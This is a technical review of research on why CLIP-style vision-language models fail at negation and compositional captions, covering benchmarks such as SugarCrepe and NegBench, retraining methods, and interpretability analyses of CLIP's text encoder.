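Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, showed how serious this problem was by testing two text-only models, one that judges whether a sentence is plausible and one that checks grammar. Each model picked the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

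The researchers then built a replacement, also called SugarCrepe. ChatGPT rewrote COCO captions into fluent, sensible foils by replacing, swapping or adding a detail, and people removed any foil that was true of the image. To balance the test, the researchers compared the scores each text-only model gave to a caption and its foil, then discarded examples until the true caption and the foil scored higher equally often and by equal margins. This left 7,512 examples, on which both text-only models had about 50% accuracy.

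Most of NegCLIP's advantage disappeared on the new test. The older methods produced the table's rule-based foils from COCO captions. The scores are percentages of correct choices.

| Foils | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, words replaced | 75.7 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Rule-based, words swapped | 71.6 | 68.8 | 94.4 |
| SugarCrepe, words replaced | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
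| SugarCrepe, words swapped | 63.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 |

On swapped-word tests, NegCLIP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from about 26 points to 4.5. Some real gain seems to remain, but it is much smaller than the original results suggested.

SugarCrepe has no negated foils, because the word "no" would identify them as foils. Park and colleagues note that two earlier negation tests, CREPE's and CC-Neg, make every negated caption false, so a model can succeed by always rejecting the caption that contains "no". Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on foils of this type. It scored 99.5% on similar foils, but on SugarCrepe it did no better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Rejecting every "no" would harm the whiteboard search, where the negated caption is true of the right image. Fair tests of negation therefore need both true and false negated captions.

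Other text-only models can still score well on a test that was balanced against two of them. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model on web data and then COCO captions, and gave it only the two captions from each SugarCrepe example. It averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP, which was also given the image. The captioning model did best on foils with an added detail, scoring 98% to 99%. Many of these can be spotted by length alone, since they are usually longer than the correct caption. CLIP did better when the foil replaced an object, scoring 90.9% compared with 71.6%.

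After examining 17 benchmarks, Udandarao and colleagues recommended taking true and false examples from the same source, using several of each, and requiring models to match captions to images and images to captions. Images need a common source as well as captions, because if the true image is a photograph and the false one is computer-generated, a model can tell them apart without using the caption.

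Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, followed most of this advice. They generated 80 realistic scenes and edited one detail at a time, such as a colour, a count or a position, to get 1,776 pairs of images that differ in 8% of their pixels on average. The captions for each pair differ only in the edited detail. A model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible orders of the four scores satisfy this, so random scoring would pass 16.7% of the time. A text-only model always fails, since it scores the same caption higher for both images.

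All 22 dual encoders in the study scored below chance, with the best, a SigLIP 2 model, reaching 13.9%. When the edit exchanged the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time. Delisle and Perona interpret this as a systematic preference for the wrong pairing, but a model insensitive to the exchange would also score close to zero, as it would on VisMin.

NegCLIP passed 7.0% of the time. Delisle and Perona conclude that training on edited captions doesn't carry over to edited images, partly because an OpenCLIP model without such training scored 7.8%. But that model also processes images in finer detail and learned from different data. The CLIP model of the same size as NegCLIP scored 4.4%, so the hard negatives and COCO fine-tuning together may have added 2.6 points, but NegCLIP is still far from reliable on near-identical images.

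## How negation failures are measured and what retraining repairs

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a test that includes both true and false negated captions. It has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations and covers photographs, videos and chest X-rays. Researchers who retrain models to handle negation now commonly report scores on it.

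### How NegBench works

The researchers adapted existing datasets: COCO, VOC2007 (photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object), MSR-VTT (captioned videos) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). For each image, they listed things present and things absent but common in similar scenes, such as a toaster missing from a kitchen. Where a dataset had no object labels, they used Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to propose absent things and an object detector to check that they were missing. They turned these lists into captions using templates, then used Llama 3.1 to make the wording more natural.

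In the retrieval task, the query is an ordinary caption with a true negation added before or after it, such as "There is no toaster in the image." The model succeeds if it ranks the labelled image in the top five. In the multiple-choice task, the model scores one image against four captions and picks the caption with the highest score. The correct caption may affirm something ("This image includes A"), deny something ("This image does not include B") or do both ("This image includes A but not B"). Each wrong caption affirms something absent or denies something present.

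COCO contains few near-identical photographs, so the researchers also used Stable Diffusion to generate pairs of images for a part of the benchmark called HardNeg-Syn. Both images in a pair show the same kind of scene and the same main object, but only one includes a second object, such as a cactus.

### Recall on negated queries

On COCO, adding a negation lowered Recall@5 by 6.8 points for OpenAI's CLIP and by 7.6 and 7.7 points for versions trained on the web collections DataComp and LAION-400M. The drops were larger on the synthetic pairs, where NegCLIP lost 23.0 points and CoN-CLIP, a model trained specifically to understand negation, lost 18.0.

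The COCO drops show that negation worsens retrieval, but they don't show that the models returned images with the unwanted object. The negated query still contains the whole original caption, so a model that ignored the added clause would score almost as well as it does on the original captions. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, tested this by deleting the negated phrase from each query. CLIP's Recall@5 rose from 47.9% to 53.6%, close to the 54.8% it gets with the original captions. The task therefore partly rewards ignoring negation. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) reports that images matching everything in a query except the negation are rare in NegBench's natural collections, so it also uses COCO-Confusion, which includes them.

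In the synthetic pairs, the clause does distinguish the right image from the wrong one, but Recall@5 counts a success whenever the right image is in the top five, even if the wrong one ranks above it. A model that ignored the clause would score both images similarly, so usually both or neither would reach the top five. A 23-point drop therefore suggests that the clause moved the text vector away from the right image, as affirmation bias would. Recall@1 would test more directly whether a model can choose between the two.

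### Multiple-choice results

Most models averaged close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best average was 39%, for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. Accuracy varied widely by type of question. On VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative.

A score of 3%, far below chance, is roughly what we would expect from a model that recognises objects well but ignores "not". Suppose an image contains a dog but no cat. The right answer is "This image does not include a cat." The wrong ones are "This image does not include a dog," "This image includes a cat" and "This image includes a cat but not a dog." A model that ignores "not" compares only the objects named, so it prefers a caption that mentions the dog, and both captions that do are wrong. This matches the errors Alhamoud and colleagues found, in which most models often chose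 captions saying that a clearly visible object was absent.

The same bias produces a very different score when the options differ only in the negation. Park and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and pairs of opposite captions, such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person not wearing glasses". A model that ignored "not" would be right half the time, and CLIP averaged 60.8% across 40 attributes, after a correction for how common each attribute is. Scores from different negation tests are hard to compare without knowing what a model that ignored negation would score on each.

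Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP models whose image encoders had 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones did no better on the multiple-choice task. Two more recent models, SigLIP and Apple's AIMV2, did no better than the CLIP models. Pokhrel and colleagues report that a large SigLIP 2 model, which is in current use, scored 25.1% on the COCO questions. The same model ranked the labelled image in the top five for 70.8% of negated COCO queries, compared with 47.9% for CLIP, so a model can retrieve better than CLIP and still have chance-level accuracy on the negation questions.

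### Plots of the caption vectors

To look for the cause, Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 sentences stating that an object is present and 24 stating that it is absent. They plotted the sentences' embeddings for several objects using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. The affirmative and negated sentences overlapped for CLIP and NegCLIP. For a Sentence Transformer, a model trained only on text, they separated by object along one direction and by negation along another. A single vector can therefore represent both the object and whether it is negated, at least when the model only has to compare sentences.

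Text vectors that overlap in such a plot may still contain information about negation, because the plot leaves out smaller differences. A model can also separate negated sentences and still choose the wrong answer. NegCLIP separated sentences like "flowers but not cats" from the others better than CLIP did, yet it scored only 16.3% on COCO questions where the right answer had this form, compared with CLIP's 38.4%. The researchers suggest that NegCLIP's text vectors distinguish these sentences but don't line up with the matching image vectors.

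### Chest X-rays

Medical searches often depend on what is absent. Zewe's *Study shows vision-language models can't handle queries with negation words* describes a radiologist looking for reports on patients who have swollen tissue but not an enlarged heart. The diagnosis could be quite different for patients who have both.

NegBench includes a medical test with two versions. In the control version, the model decides whether an X-ray shows lung opacity or atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue). In the negated version, it decides whether or not the X-ray shows lung opacity. Accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negated version for BioMedCLIP, a general biomedical model, and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. CONCH is designed for pathology, which mainly involves microscope images of tissue, so its result is weaker evidence about X-ray search.

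Stating a negated finding positively can prevent the failure. In an example from *Layer-Specific Fine-Tuning for Improved Negation Handling* (2026), medical models chose the right description of an X-ray when it included "Aerated alveoli are seen" but failed when it said "No pneumonia is seen" instead. Both phrases describe the same finding here, so the wording caused the failure rather than the image.

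Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tested searches for a single condition, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), using 99 prompts and 70 X-rays, half of which showed an effusion. CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford, often returned images with an effusion when the prompt ruled it out. The researchers retrained its text encoder on 230 images. Ordinary contrastive training improved accuracy on negated and composite prompts by about 10%. Adding an opposite prompt and an opposite image to each example improved it by nearly 15%. Accuracy on positive prompts fell slightly in both cases. The test is small, but it measures negation quite directly because "no pleural effusion" contains nothing else for the model to match.

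Queries that combine two findings are harder to interpret. In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) searched 5,159 X-rays with queries of the form "A and B" and "A and no B" for every pair of ten findings. A program had already extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports. The table gives percentages of the top five results.

| Model | "A and B": image shows both (correct) | "A and no B": image shows both (wrong) | "A and no B": correct |
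|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.7 | 2.2 | 15.1 |
| BioMedCLIP | 5.3 | 4.9 | 16.2 |
| CXR-CLIP | 11.1 | 2.7 | 20.0 |
| CXR-CLIP, retrained | 19.6 | 1.6 | 42.0 |

CXR-CLIP returned images with both findings about a quarter as often when the query said "no B", so it responded to the negation. It learned from radiology reports, which routinely mention absent findings, so this result fits the view that web-trained models ignore negation partly because their training captions rarely contain it. The general models returned images with both findings about equally often for both queries, but this is weak evidence because they were so poor at recognising the findings.

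Most of CXR-CLIP's errors have a different cause. Only 22.7% of its results for "A and no B" showed A (20.0% correct plus 2.7% showing both), compared with 50.0% when the query was just "A". Adding the negated clause made the model much worse at finding A, even though it rarely returned an image with both findings.

Erez and colleagues retrained CXR-CLIP using a list of numbers for each caption, with 1 for a finding stated as present, −1 for one stated as absent and 0 for one not mentioned. The dot product of two lists is positive if the captions mostly agree and negative if they mostly conflict. For example, "edema and no consolidation" has a dot product of 1 with "edema" and −1 with "consolidation". Training raised the similarity scores between images and captions whose lists agreed, and penalized high scores between those whose lists conflicted.

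Much of the improvement from 20.0% to 42.0% did not depend on negated captions. Training with the standard contrastive loss on the same short captions already raised the score to 35.5%. Training with the new loss on captions that named a single finding, none of them negated, raised it to 34.0%, but the share of images showing both findings did not fall (3.2%, compared with 2.7% before training). Short captions therefore mainly helped the model find A, and the full method was needed to reduce the direct contradictions to 1.6%.

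These scores count "no B" as satisfied unless the report confirms B, but 81% of the labels are missing because reports don't mention most findings. When the report had to rule out B explicitly, the scores fell to 5.3% for CXR-CLIP and 8.6% for the retrained model. The stricter rule probably understates success, since doctors often leave out absent findings.

### Training on millions of negated captions

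Alhamoud and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP by adding negations to CC12M, a web collection of about 10 million image-text pairs. Llama 3.1 listed the objects in each caption and suggested related objects that might be absent. An object detector checked both lists against the image, and Llama 3.1 then wrote new captions. One dataset, CC12M-NegCap, has three captions per image, each with a true negation, about 30 million in total. The other, CC12M-NegMCQ, has one true caption and three false ones per image. Together they form CC12M-NegFull.

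Training on NegCap used CLIP's usual contrastive loss. For NegFull, the researchers added a loss for choosing the true caption from the four options:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}$$

The weight *α* sets the balance between the two losses. The NegFull results for CLIP below match those the researchers report for an *α* of 0.99. The researchers also trained on the original CC12M captions, so the effect of the negations can be separated from that of further training. All figures are percentages on COCO.

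| Model | Training captions | Recall@5, ordinary queries | Recall@5, negated queries | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | Plain CC12M | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CLIP | NegCap | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | NegFull | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | None | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | Plain CC12M | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| NegCLIP | NegCap | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
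| NegCLIP | NegFull | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

NegCap raised CLIP's recall on negated queries by 9.8 points, but the plain captions alone raised it by 6.5, so only the remaining 3.3 points can be credited to the negations. NegCap also narrowed the gap between ordinary and negated queries from 6.8 points to 0.7. A model could also narrow the gap by learning to ignore the negated clause, so the retrieval scores can't show whether CLIP learned to understand negation.

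The multiple-choice scores are better evidence, because ignoring "not" leads to wrong answers on those questions. Retraining on plain captions, the control, lowered CLIP's score to 34.7%. NegCap scored 47.3%, which is 12.6 points above the control and 8.1 points above the original model. NegFull scored higher, at 54.4%, but its training included four-option questions built much like those in the test, so part of this gain may come from practice with the format.

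NegFull also lowered CLIP's recall on ordinary queries to 54.2%, slightly below the original model's, whereas training on the plain captions raised it to 58.8%. On video, NegFull lowered CLIP's recall on negated queries from 45.8% to 43.9%, while NegCap raised it to 53.5%. NegCLIP showed almost no such trade-off on COCO, where its ordinary recall was 68.7% before any extra training and 69.0% after NegFull.

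Pokhrel and colleagues give the COCO multiple-choice scores by type of correct answer. Their overall figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Affirms | Denies | Does both | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.0 | 6.6 | 38.4 | 39.2 |
| CLIP with NegFull | 73.1 | 33.2 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
| NegCLIP | 49.2 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 26.8 |
| NegCLIP with NegFull | 81.0 | 25.9 | 60.1 | 56.5 |
| CoN-CLIP | 15.6 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

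After training on tens of millions of generated captions, CLIP still chose a correct denial only a third of the time, and NegCLIP performed at chance. Most of NegCLIP's improvement came on the other two types of question. Pokhrel and colleagues' own method instead left CLIP's encoders unchanged and scored the denied object separately. It reached 68.1% on denials and 70.3% overall without using the other answer options.

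### CoN-CLIP

*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoN-CLIP before NegBench existed. Its dataset, CC-Neg, has 228,246 images, each with a true caption and a false one that denies something in the picture. Google's language model PaLM 2 split each true caption into a subject and the things said about it, then negated one of them. "A woman walks her dog on the beach" became "A woman walks on the beach without her dog."

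The researchers also found a distractor image to fit each foil roughly. For a caption about a building at sunset, this would be a building without the sunset. They then trained CLIP's text encoder on three tasks at once:

- match each image to its true caption, with the foils as additional wrong options
- match each true caption to its image, with the distractors as additional wrong options
- match each distractor to its negated caption

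Accuracy on 40,000 CC-Neg examples held out from training rose from 65.7% to 99.7%. But a model can pass this test by rejecting negation words, and the comparison of training tasks supports this explanation. Training only on the task with caption foils gave 99.8% accuracy, while training only on the task with distractor images gave 56.1%, worse than the original CLIP.

Singh and colleagues also classified images with prompts such as "this is not a photo of a cat". A model that handles "not" correctly should not match this prompt to cat images, so its classification accuracy should fall sharply. Adding "not" lowered accuracy by an average of 0.98 points across eight datasets for CLIP and 62.03 points for CoN-CLIP. A large drop does not prove that a model handles negation correctly, because a model that gave every negated prompt the same vector could not tell "not a cat" from "not a car", and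 its accuracy would also fall to about chance.

This appears to have happened. In Alhamoud and colleagues' plots, CoN-CLIP separated negated sentences from affirmative ones, but the negated sentences clustered around a single point regardless of which object they named. Sentences that affirmed one object and denied another also moved towards a common point. In search, such a model can lose track of the rest of the query. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that CoN-CLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge".

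CoN-CLIP scored 15.6% on NegBench's COCO questions where the correct caption is affirmative. A model that simply rejected every caption with a "no" would do well on those questions, so CoN-CLIP is not doing that. Its accuracy on ordinary image classification matched or exceeded CLIP's on all eight datasets, so checks on standard tasks would not have revealed the problem.

In the newer *HANCLIP*, Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) used much less of the same data. They trained three CLIP-type models on 20,000 CC-Neg examples, adding to each example a true caption with negation words that don't change its meaning, such as "There is no doubt that" followed by the original caption. They report average improvements of more than 17% on negated retrieval but only about 4.4% on multiple choice. The difference may arise because such captions teach the model to discount some uses of "no", which helps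 with NegBench's retrieval task even when the model hasn't learned what is absent.

### NegationCLIP and NegRefCOCOg

Park and colleagues started from the image rather than the caption. A language model suggested an object likely to appear in each COCO photograph, a multimodal language model confirmed that it was absent, and the language model added a statement to the caption saying so. This produced 147,000 image-text pairs. Another 82,000 came from questions answered "no" in VQAv2, a collection of questions about images. These pairs cover missing objects as well as attributes and actions, such as a dog that is not running.

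The researchers used these pairs to train CLIP's text encoder and left the image encoder unchanged. The resulting model, NegationCLIP, can therefore search a collection using image vectors that CLIP has already computed.

They also built a test, NegRefCOCOg, from phrases that people wrote to distinguish similar things within one photograph, such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant". The model gets a phrase and two image regions showing the same kind of object, and must choose the region that fits. It can't succeed just by recognizing the object, or by rejecting negation words, since every phrase contains a negation. NegRefCOCOg is therefore closer than the COCO retrieval task to a search among near-identical images, but it has only 440 phrases.

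The table gives percentages for the smallest CLIP model. In the random-object version, the added negations were about random objects instead of plausible ones. VALSE is an older test in which the model chooses between a caption stating that something is present and one stating that it is absent.

| Model | NegRefCOCOg | VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.7 | 71.0 |
| CoN-CLIP | 55.5 | 71.7 |
| CLIP, trained with random absent objects | 62.1 | 73.8 |
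| CLIP, trained with plausible absent objects | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| NegationCLIP (plausible objects and VQAv2) | 64.1 | 80.2 |

NegationCLIP gained 6.4 points on NegRefCOCOg, but a version trained on captions that negate randomly chosen objects gained 4.3. The difference of about 2 points amounts to nine phrases, which could be chance for one model. But the random-object version was also 2.7 to 3.4 points behind NegationCLIP for the three larger models, so choosing plausible objects probably does help. It made a larger difference on VALSE, where it accounted for most of the gain.

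NegationCLIP's Recall@5 on ordinary COCO queries also rose, from 54.8% to 68.0%. This is almost the same as NegCLIP's 68.7%, and both models were trained on COCO captions, so the increase probably comes from training on COCO rather than on negation. Training on COCO could also explain part of the gain on NegRefCOCOg, which uses COCO photographs. A version trained on the same captions without the added negations would help separate the two effects.

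### When several images fit the query

Recall@k is also a flawed measure of negation because NegBench labels only one image as correct for each query, though many others may fit. For example, one query describes a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight. COCO has several images of such kitchens, but the benchmark counts the unlabelled ones as wrong. Sammani and colleagues call these matching but unlabelled images *false negatives*.

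They replaced the labels with two questions about the retrieved image, answered by a multimodal language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. A language model first writes the questions from the query. For the whiteboard query, the questions might be "Is a man standing at a whiteboard, holding a marker?" and "Is there text in the image?" If Qwen3-VL answers "yes" to the first, it gets the second, which covers the negated item. The image satisfies the whole query only if the second answer is "no".

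The table gives percentages for the top-ranked image on NegBench's COCO queries, as judged by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. CLIP-CC12M is CLIP trained on Alhamoud and colleagues' negated captions. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of images that satisfy the negation among those that fit the rest of the query.

| Model | Labelled image ranked first | Fits the rest of the query | Fits the whole query | Negation holds when the rest fits |
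|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| CoN-CLIP | 26 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 37 | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 28 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

CLIP ranked a fitting image first for 40.3% of queries, but its top image was correct according to the labels for only 24%, so about four in ten of its acceptable answers counted as errors. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters gave similar results. For every model, its figure in the last column was within about one point of the larger judge's. However, the two judges are from the same family and may make the same mistakes.

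CLIP's 85% doesn't show that it understands most negations, because many kitchens have no person in them and a model that ignored the negation would often satisfy it by luck. Running the same check on queries with the negated phrase deleted would show how often this happens.

Differences between models are more informative. Of the retrieved images that fit the rest of the query, about 15% of CLIP's and 12% of CLIP-CC12M's contained what the query excluded. Training on negated captions therefore removed only about a sixth of these failures. Sammani and colleagues don't specify which of the CC12M datasets this model was trained on. Its Recall@5 of 51% is closer to the published figure for NegFull than for NegCap, so it may have been trained on NegFull, and training on NegCap might work better.

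CoN-CLIP's 88% also shows how a single score can mislead. The model tends to give all negated captions the same vector, but this barely shows in its score, probably because NegBench queries contain a full caption as well as the negation. The problem is much clearer with short queries, such as the one about the kitchen with no fridge.

NegCLIP satisfied the whole query 12.8 percentage points more often than CLIP, but little of that lead comes from negation. If NegCLIP had kept its 62.0% on the rest of the query but satisfied negations only as often as CLIP, it would still have scored 52.9%, 0.2 points below its actual result. Sammani and colleagues attribute the lead to training captions that contrast attributes, spatial relations and negations, but familiarity with COCO captions more likely explains most of it. NegCLIP's hard negatives came from swapping words, and fine-tuning on COCO without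 them improved ordinary retrieval just as much.

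## What the text encoder does with the word "no"

Retraining CLIP on millions of negated captions fixed only part of the problem. Whether a fix that takes less compute could work depends on where the negation is lost. The text encoder may discard it, leaving almost no trace of the "no" in the vector for "there is no text", in which case the encoder itself has to change. Or the vector may contain the negation in a form that barely affects its dot product with an image vector, and then a small correction to the text vector or the score might be enough.

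### Tracing "no" through the layers

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) searched CLIP's text encoder for the parts that process "no". They used 505 examples from VALSE, which pairs sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". The negated sentence is the false caption in about half the examples and the true one in the rest. They dropped 15 examples with unusual wording and added "some" to plain plural sentences so that both sentences in a pair had the same number of tokens. CLIP then chose the true caption 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

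Their method, *causal tracing*, copies one piece of the encoder's internal state from the negated sentence into the plain one and measures how far the score moves:

1. Score the photograph against both sentences, and record the hidden state of every token at every layer for the negated one.
2. Run the plain sentence again. At one layer *l* and one token position *p*, replace its hidden state with the recorded one, and let the later layers continue from there.
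3. Calculate how much of the original difference in score the copy reproduces.
4. Repeat for every combination of layer and position.

The number from step 3 is the causal tracing effect:

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{S_{\text{plain}}-S^{*}_{\text{plain}}(l,p)}{S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{neg}}}$$

$S_{\text{plain}}$ and $S_{\text{neg}}$ are the photograph's scores with the plain and negated sentences, and $S^{*}_{\text{plain}}$ is its score with the plain sentence after the copy. If the plain sentence scores 0.26, the negated one scores 0.24, and copying one hidden state lowers the plain sentence's score to 0.25, the effect is 0.5.

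Two of the values have to be 1. Before the first layer, the sentences differ in only one token, so copying that token's vector reproduces the whole negated sentence. CLIP uses only the end-of-text token after the last layer, so copying that token's hidden state reproduces the negated score exactly. The values in between are informative because they show how the effect of the differing token reaches the end-of-text token.

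Up to layer 3, nearly all the effect stayed at the position of "no". At layer 4, it dropped sharply at that position and moved to the last two, the full stop and the end-of-text token. These two mattered about equally in layers 4 to 7, where no single position reproduced more than 60% of the difference. From layer 8, the effect was concentrated in the end-of-text token.

When the negated sentence was the true caption, the first token of the object's name also had an effect, mostly in the middle layers. The text encoder never receives the image, so it processes a sentence the same way whether or not the sentence is true. The effect more likely arises because a different part of the text vector determines the score when the object isn't in the picture. Quantmeyer and colleagues instead speculate that CLIP needs a stronger representation of the object to check that it appears nowhere in the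 image.

The published maps average only the 153 examples in which CLIP handled negation correctly by a clear margin, leaving out 295 near-ties and 42 clear errors. The method suits near-ties badly because it measures each effect as a fraction of the difference between the two scores, which is small in a near-tie. The sentences are also short templates with "no" a few tokens before the end, so a negation in the middle of a long description may not follow the same route.

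### Attention to "no"

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads, several in each layer. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can take information from. Quantmeyer and colleagues measured how much more weight each head gave to "no" than to the "some" or "a" in the matching affirmative sentence. Only 8% of heads had a difference above 0.1, and most of these were in the early layers.

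The strongest attention head was in layer 4, where the full stop attended to "no". This matches the tracing results, in which information about the negation moved to the last two positions at that layer. The head was also among the strongest on 554 negated non-caption sentences from another collection.

The heads attended to "no" about equally whether CLIP chose the right caption or the wrong one, and no head's attention to the word had a correlation above 0.2 with CLIP's margin. Attention depends only on the text, and these texts are so similar that it probably varied too little to predict much. Still, the heads did attend to "no" in the examples that CLIP got wrong, so a lack of attention to the word doesn't explain the errors.

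Some of the errors come from the image. Among photographs that show the named object, CLIP's margin tended to increase with the object's size (a correlation of 0.32). When the object filled at least a tenth of the picture, CLIP was right 85% of the time.

### Steering along a negation direction

Negation is easy to detect in the end-of-text token's hidden state. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions and used a language model to write a negated version of each, with varied wording. They recorded the token's hidden state at every layer and trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to tell the original captions from the negated ones. On held-out captions, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at layer 4 for all three CLIP models they tested.

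This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the classifier could succeed with any encoder that preserved a trace of words like "no" and "without". The language model may also have changed the length or style of the captions, which would give the classifier another signal.

The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which points from plain captions towards negated ones. Sammani and colleagues pushed the hidden state *h* of a negated query along it:

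$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

Here *w* is the direction scaled to length one, and multiplying it by the length of *h* makes the two vectors equally long. The strength *α* was 0.13, which turns a hidden state at right angles to *w* about 8.5 degrees towards it. The researchers applied this steering at every layer, each with its own direction, and left CLIP's weights unchanged. Stronger steering lowered accuracy, presumably because it obscured the rest of the query.

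They tested steering on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", with 25,000 COCO images to search. Qwen3-VL judged whether each retrieved image fitted the whole query. The table gives the percentage of retrieved images that did.

| Model | Training examples | Top image, 32-billion judge | Top image, 8-billion judge | Average of top five, 32-billion judge |
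|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 44.9 | 46.0 | 44.9 |
| CoN-CLIP | 228,000 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| NegCLIP | 120,000 | 46.0 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 12 million | 53.1 | 55.9 | 49.8 |
| CLIP with steering | 4,000 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 53.3 |

For the top image, steering did about as well as retraining on 12 million examples. Steering led by only 11 queries with the largest judge, and retraining led by 1.0 and 2.2 points with the two smaller ones. Over the top five images, steering led with all three judges. The researchers seem to have chosen *α* by its score on SimpleNeg itself, which would favour steering somewhat.

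Steering used only 4,000 captions and their negated versions, with no images, so even a tie with retraining suggests that much of what retraining added was already available in the encoder. But both methods returned a wrong image first for nearly half the queries. The scores also don't show how much of the gain came from excluding the unwanted object rather than from matching the rest of the query better.

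Sammani and colleagues also wrote ten queries for unusual scenes, such as "a book not made of paper", and generated images that did and didn't fit them. Steering put a fitting image first for eight queries, compared with six for CLIP and five for CLIP-CC12M. With only ten queries, these differences could easily be due to chance.

*What CLIP knows but cannot say* (2026), by Lu, Chen and Chaterji, is also about CLIP's intermediate layers. Pokhrel and colleagues cite it as work on recovering negation without changing the model's weights.

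### How far "not" moves the text vector

The hidden states matter for search only through the final text vector. Alshehri and colleagues measured how much the word "not" changes that vector for each of a range of COCO objects *X*:

$$\Delta_X=t_{\text{not }X}-t_X$$

The shift $\Delta_X$ had an average length of 0.31. For unit vectors, this means that "X" and "not X" have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The shifts for different objects pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. These directions were also roughly right, since when the researchers ranked images by the shift alone, an image without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

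The score of an image with the negated text has two parts:

$$v^{\top}t_{\text{not }X}=v^{\top}t_X+v^{\top}\Delta_X$$

The second part, the change from adding "not", averaged −0.017 for images that showed the object and +0.008 for images that didn't, so images without the object gained 0.025 on average relative to images with it. But the first part, the ordinary score for "X", is higher for images that show X, usually by more than this change can offset.

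This explains how CLIP can pass some negation tests and still fail at search. When a test asks CLIP to choose between "X" and "not X" for one image, the first part is the same for both captions and cancels out, so only the shift affects the choice. In a search, the text is fixed and the images vary, so the first part doesn't cancel out. For queries of the form "no X", CLIP ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11.2% of the time.

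Retraining hardly changed this. In tests by Alshehri and colleagues, five retrained models, including NegationCLIP and the two trained on NegFull, ordered 9.3% to 19.0% of such pairs correctly. Queries that contain only a negation are unusual, but they isolate the effect of "no".

To test whether the negation was present but too weak, the researchers split the vector for a negated query into two parts, one along the vector for the object and one perpendicular to it. As they scaled up the perpendicular part, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 12% to about 66%.

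Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents negation and that the fault lies in how the dot product combines the evidence. The rise to 66% supports this, since the information was already in the vector. But even with the remainder dominating the score, a third of the pairs were in the wrong order, so the encoder also seems to be at fault.

The amount of recoverable information depends on the wording. The remainder alone ordered 65% of pairs correctly for "not a X", 59% for "without a X", 55% for "lacking a X" and 53% for "no X", which is the most natural phrase for a search but did barely better than chance.

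For "neither A nor B", the remainder ordered only 17% of pairs correctly. It usually gave higher scores to images that showed the objects, so amplifying it could not help. The text vector for these queries mostly encodes the mention of two objects, rather than a weak signal to exclude them.

### Colours that both vectors record but the score misses

Researchers have had a similar dispute about attributes. CLIP often can't tell "an orange square and a blue triangle" from the same phrase with the colours swapped. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether the vectors lack information about which colour goes with which shape or the score doesn't use it.

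On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes, CLIP ranked the true caption above the one with swapped colours only 58% of the time. The researchers then trained separate linear classifiers on the text vectors and the image vectors. For example, one classifier picked the cube's colour from eight options. On colour-shape combinations left out of training, the classifiers were 100% accurate for text and 96% for images.

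Guessing would be right about 12% of the time, but that is too low a baseline. The researchers also trained encoders to recognise which colours were present without linking them to shapes. Classifiers still recovered the right colour 85% of the time from these encoders' text vectors and 66% from their image vectors. The image result is therefore more convincing than the text result.

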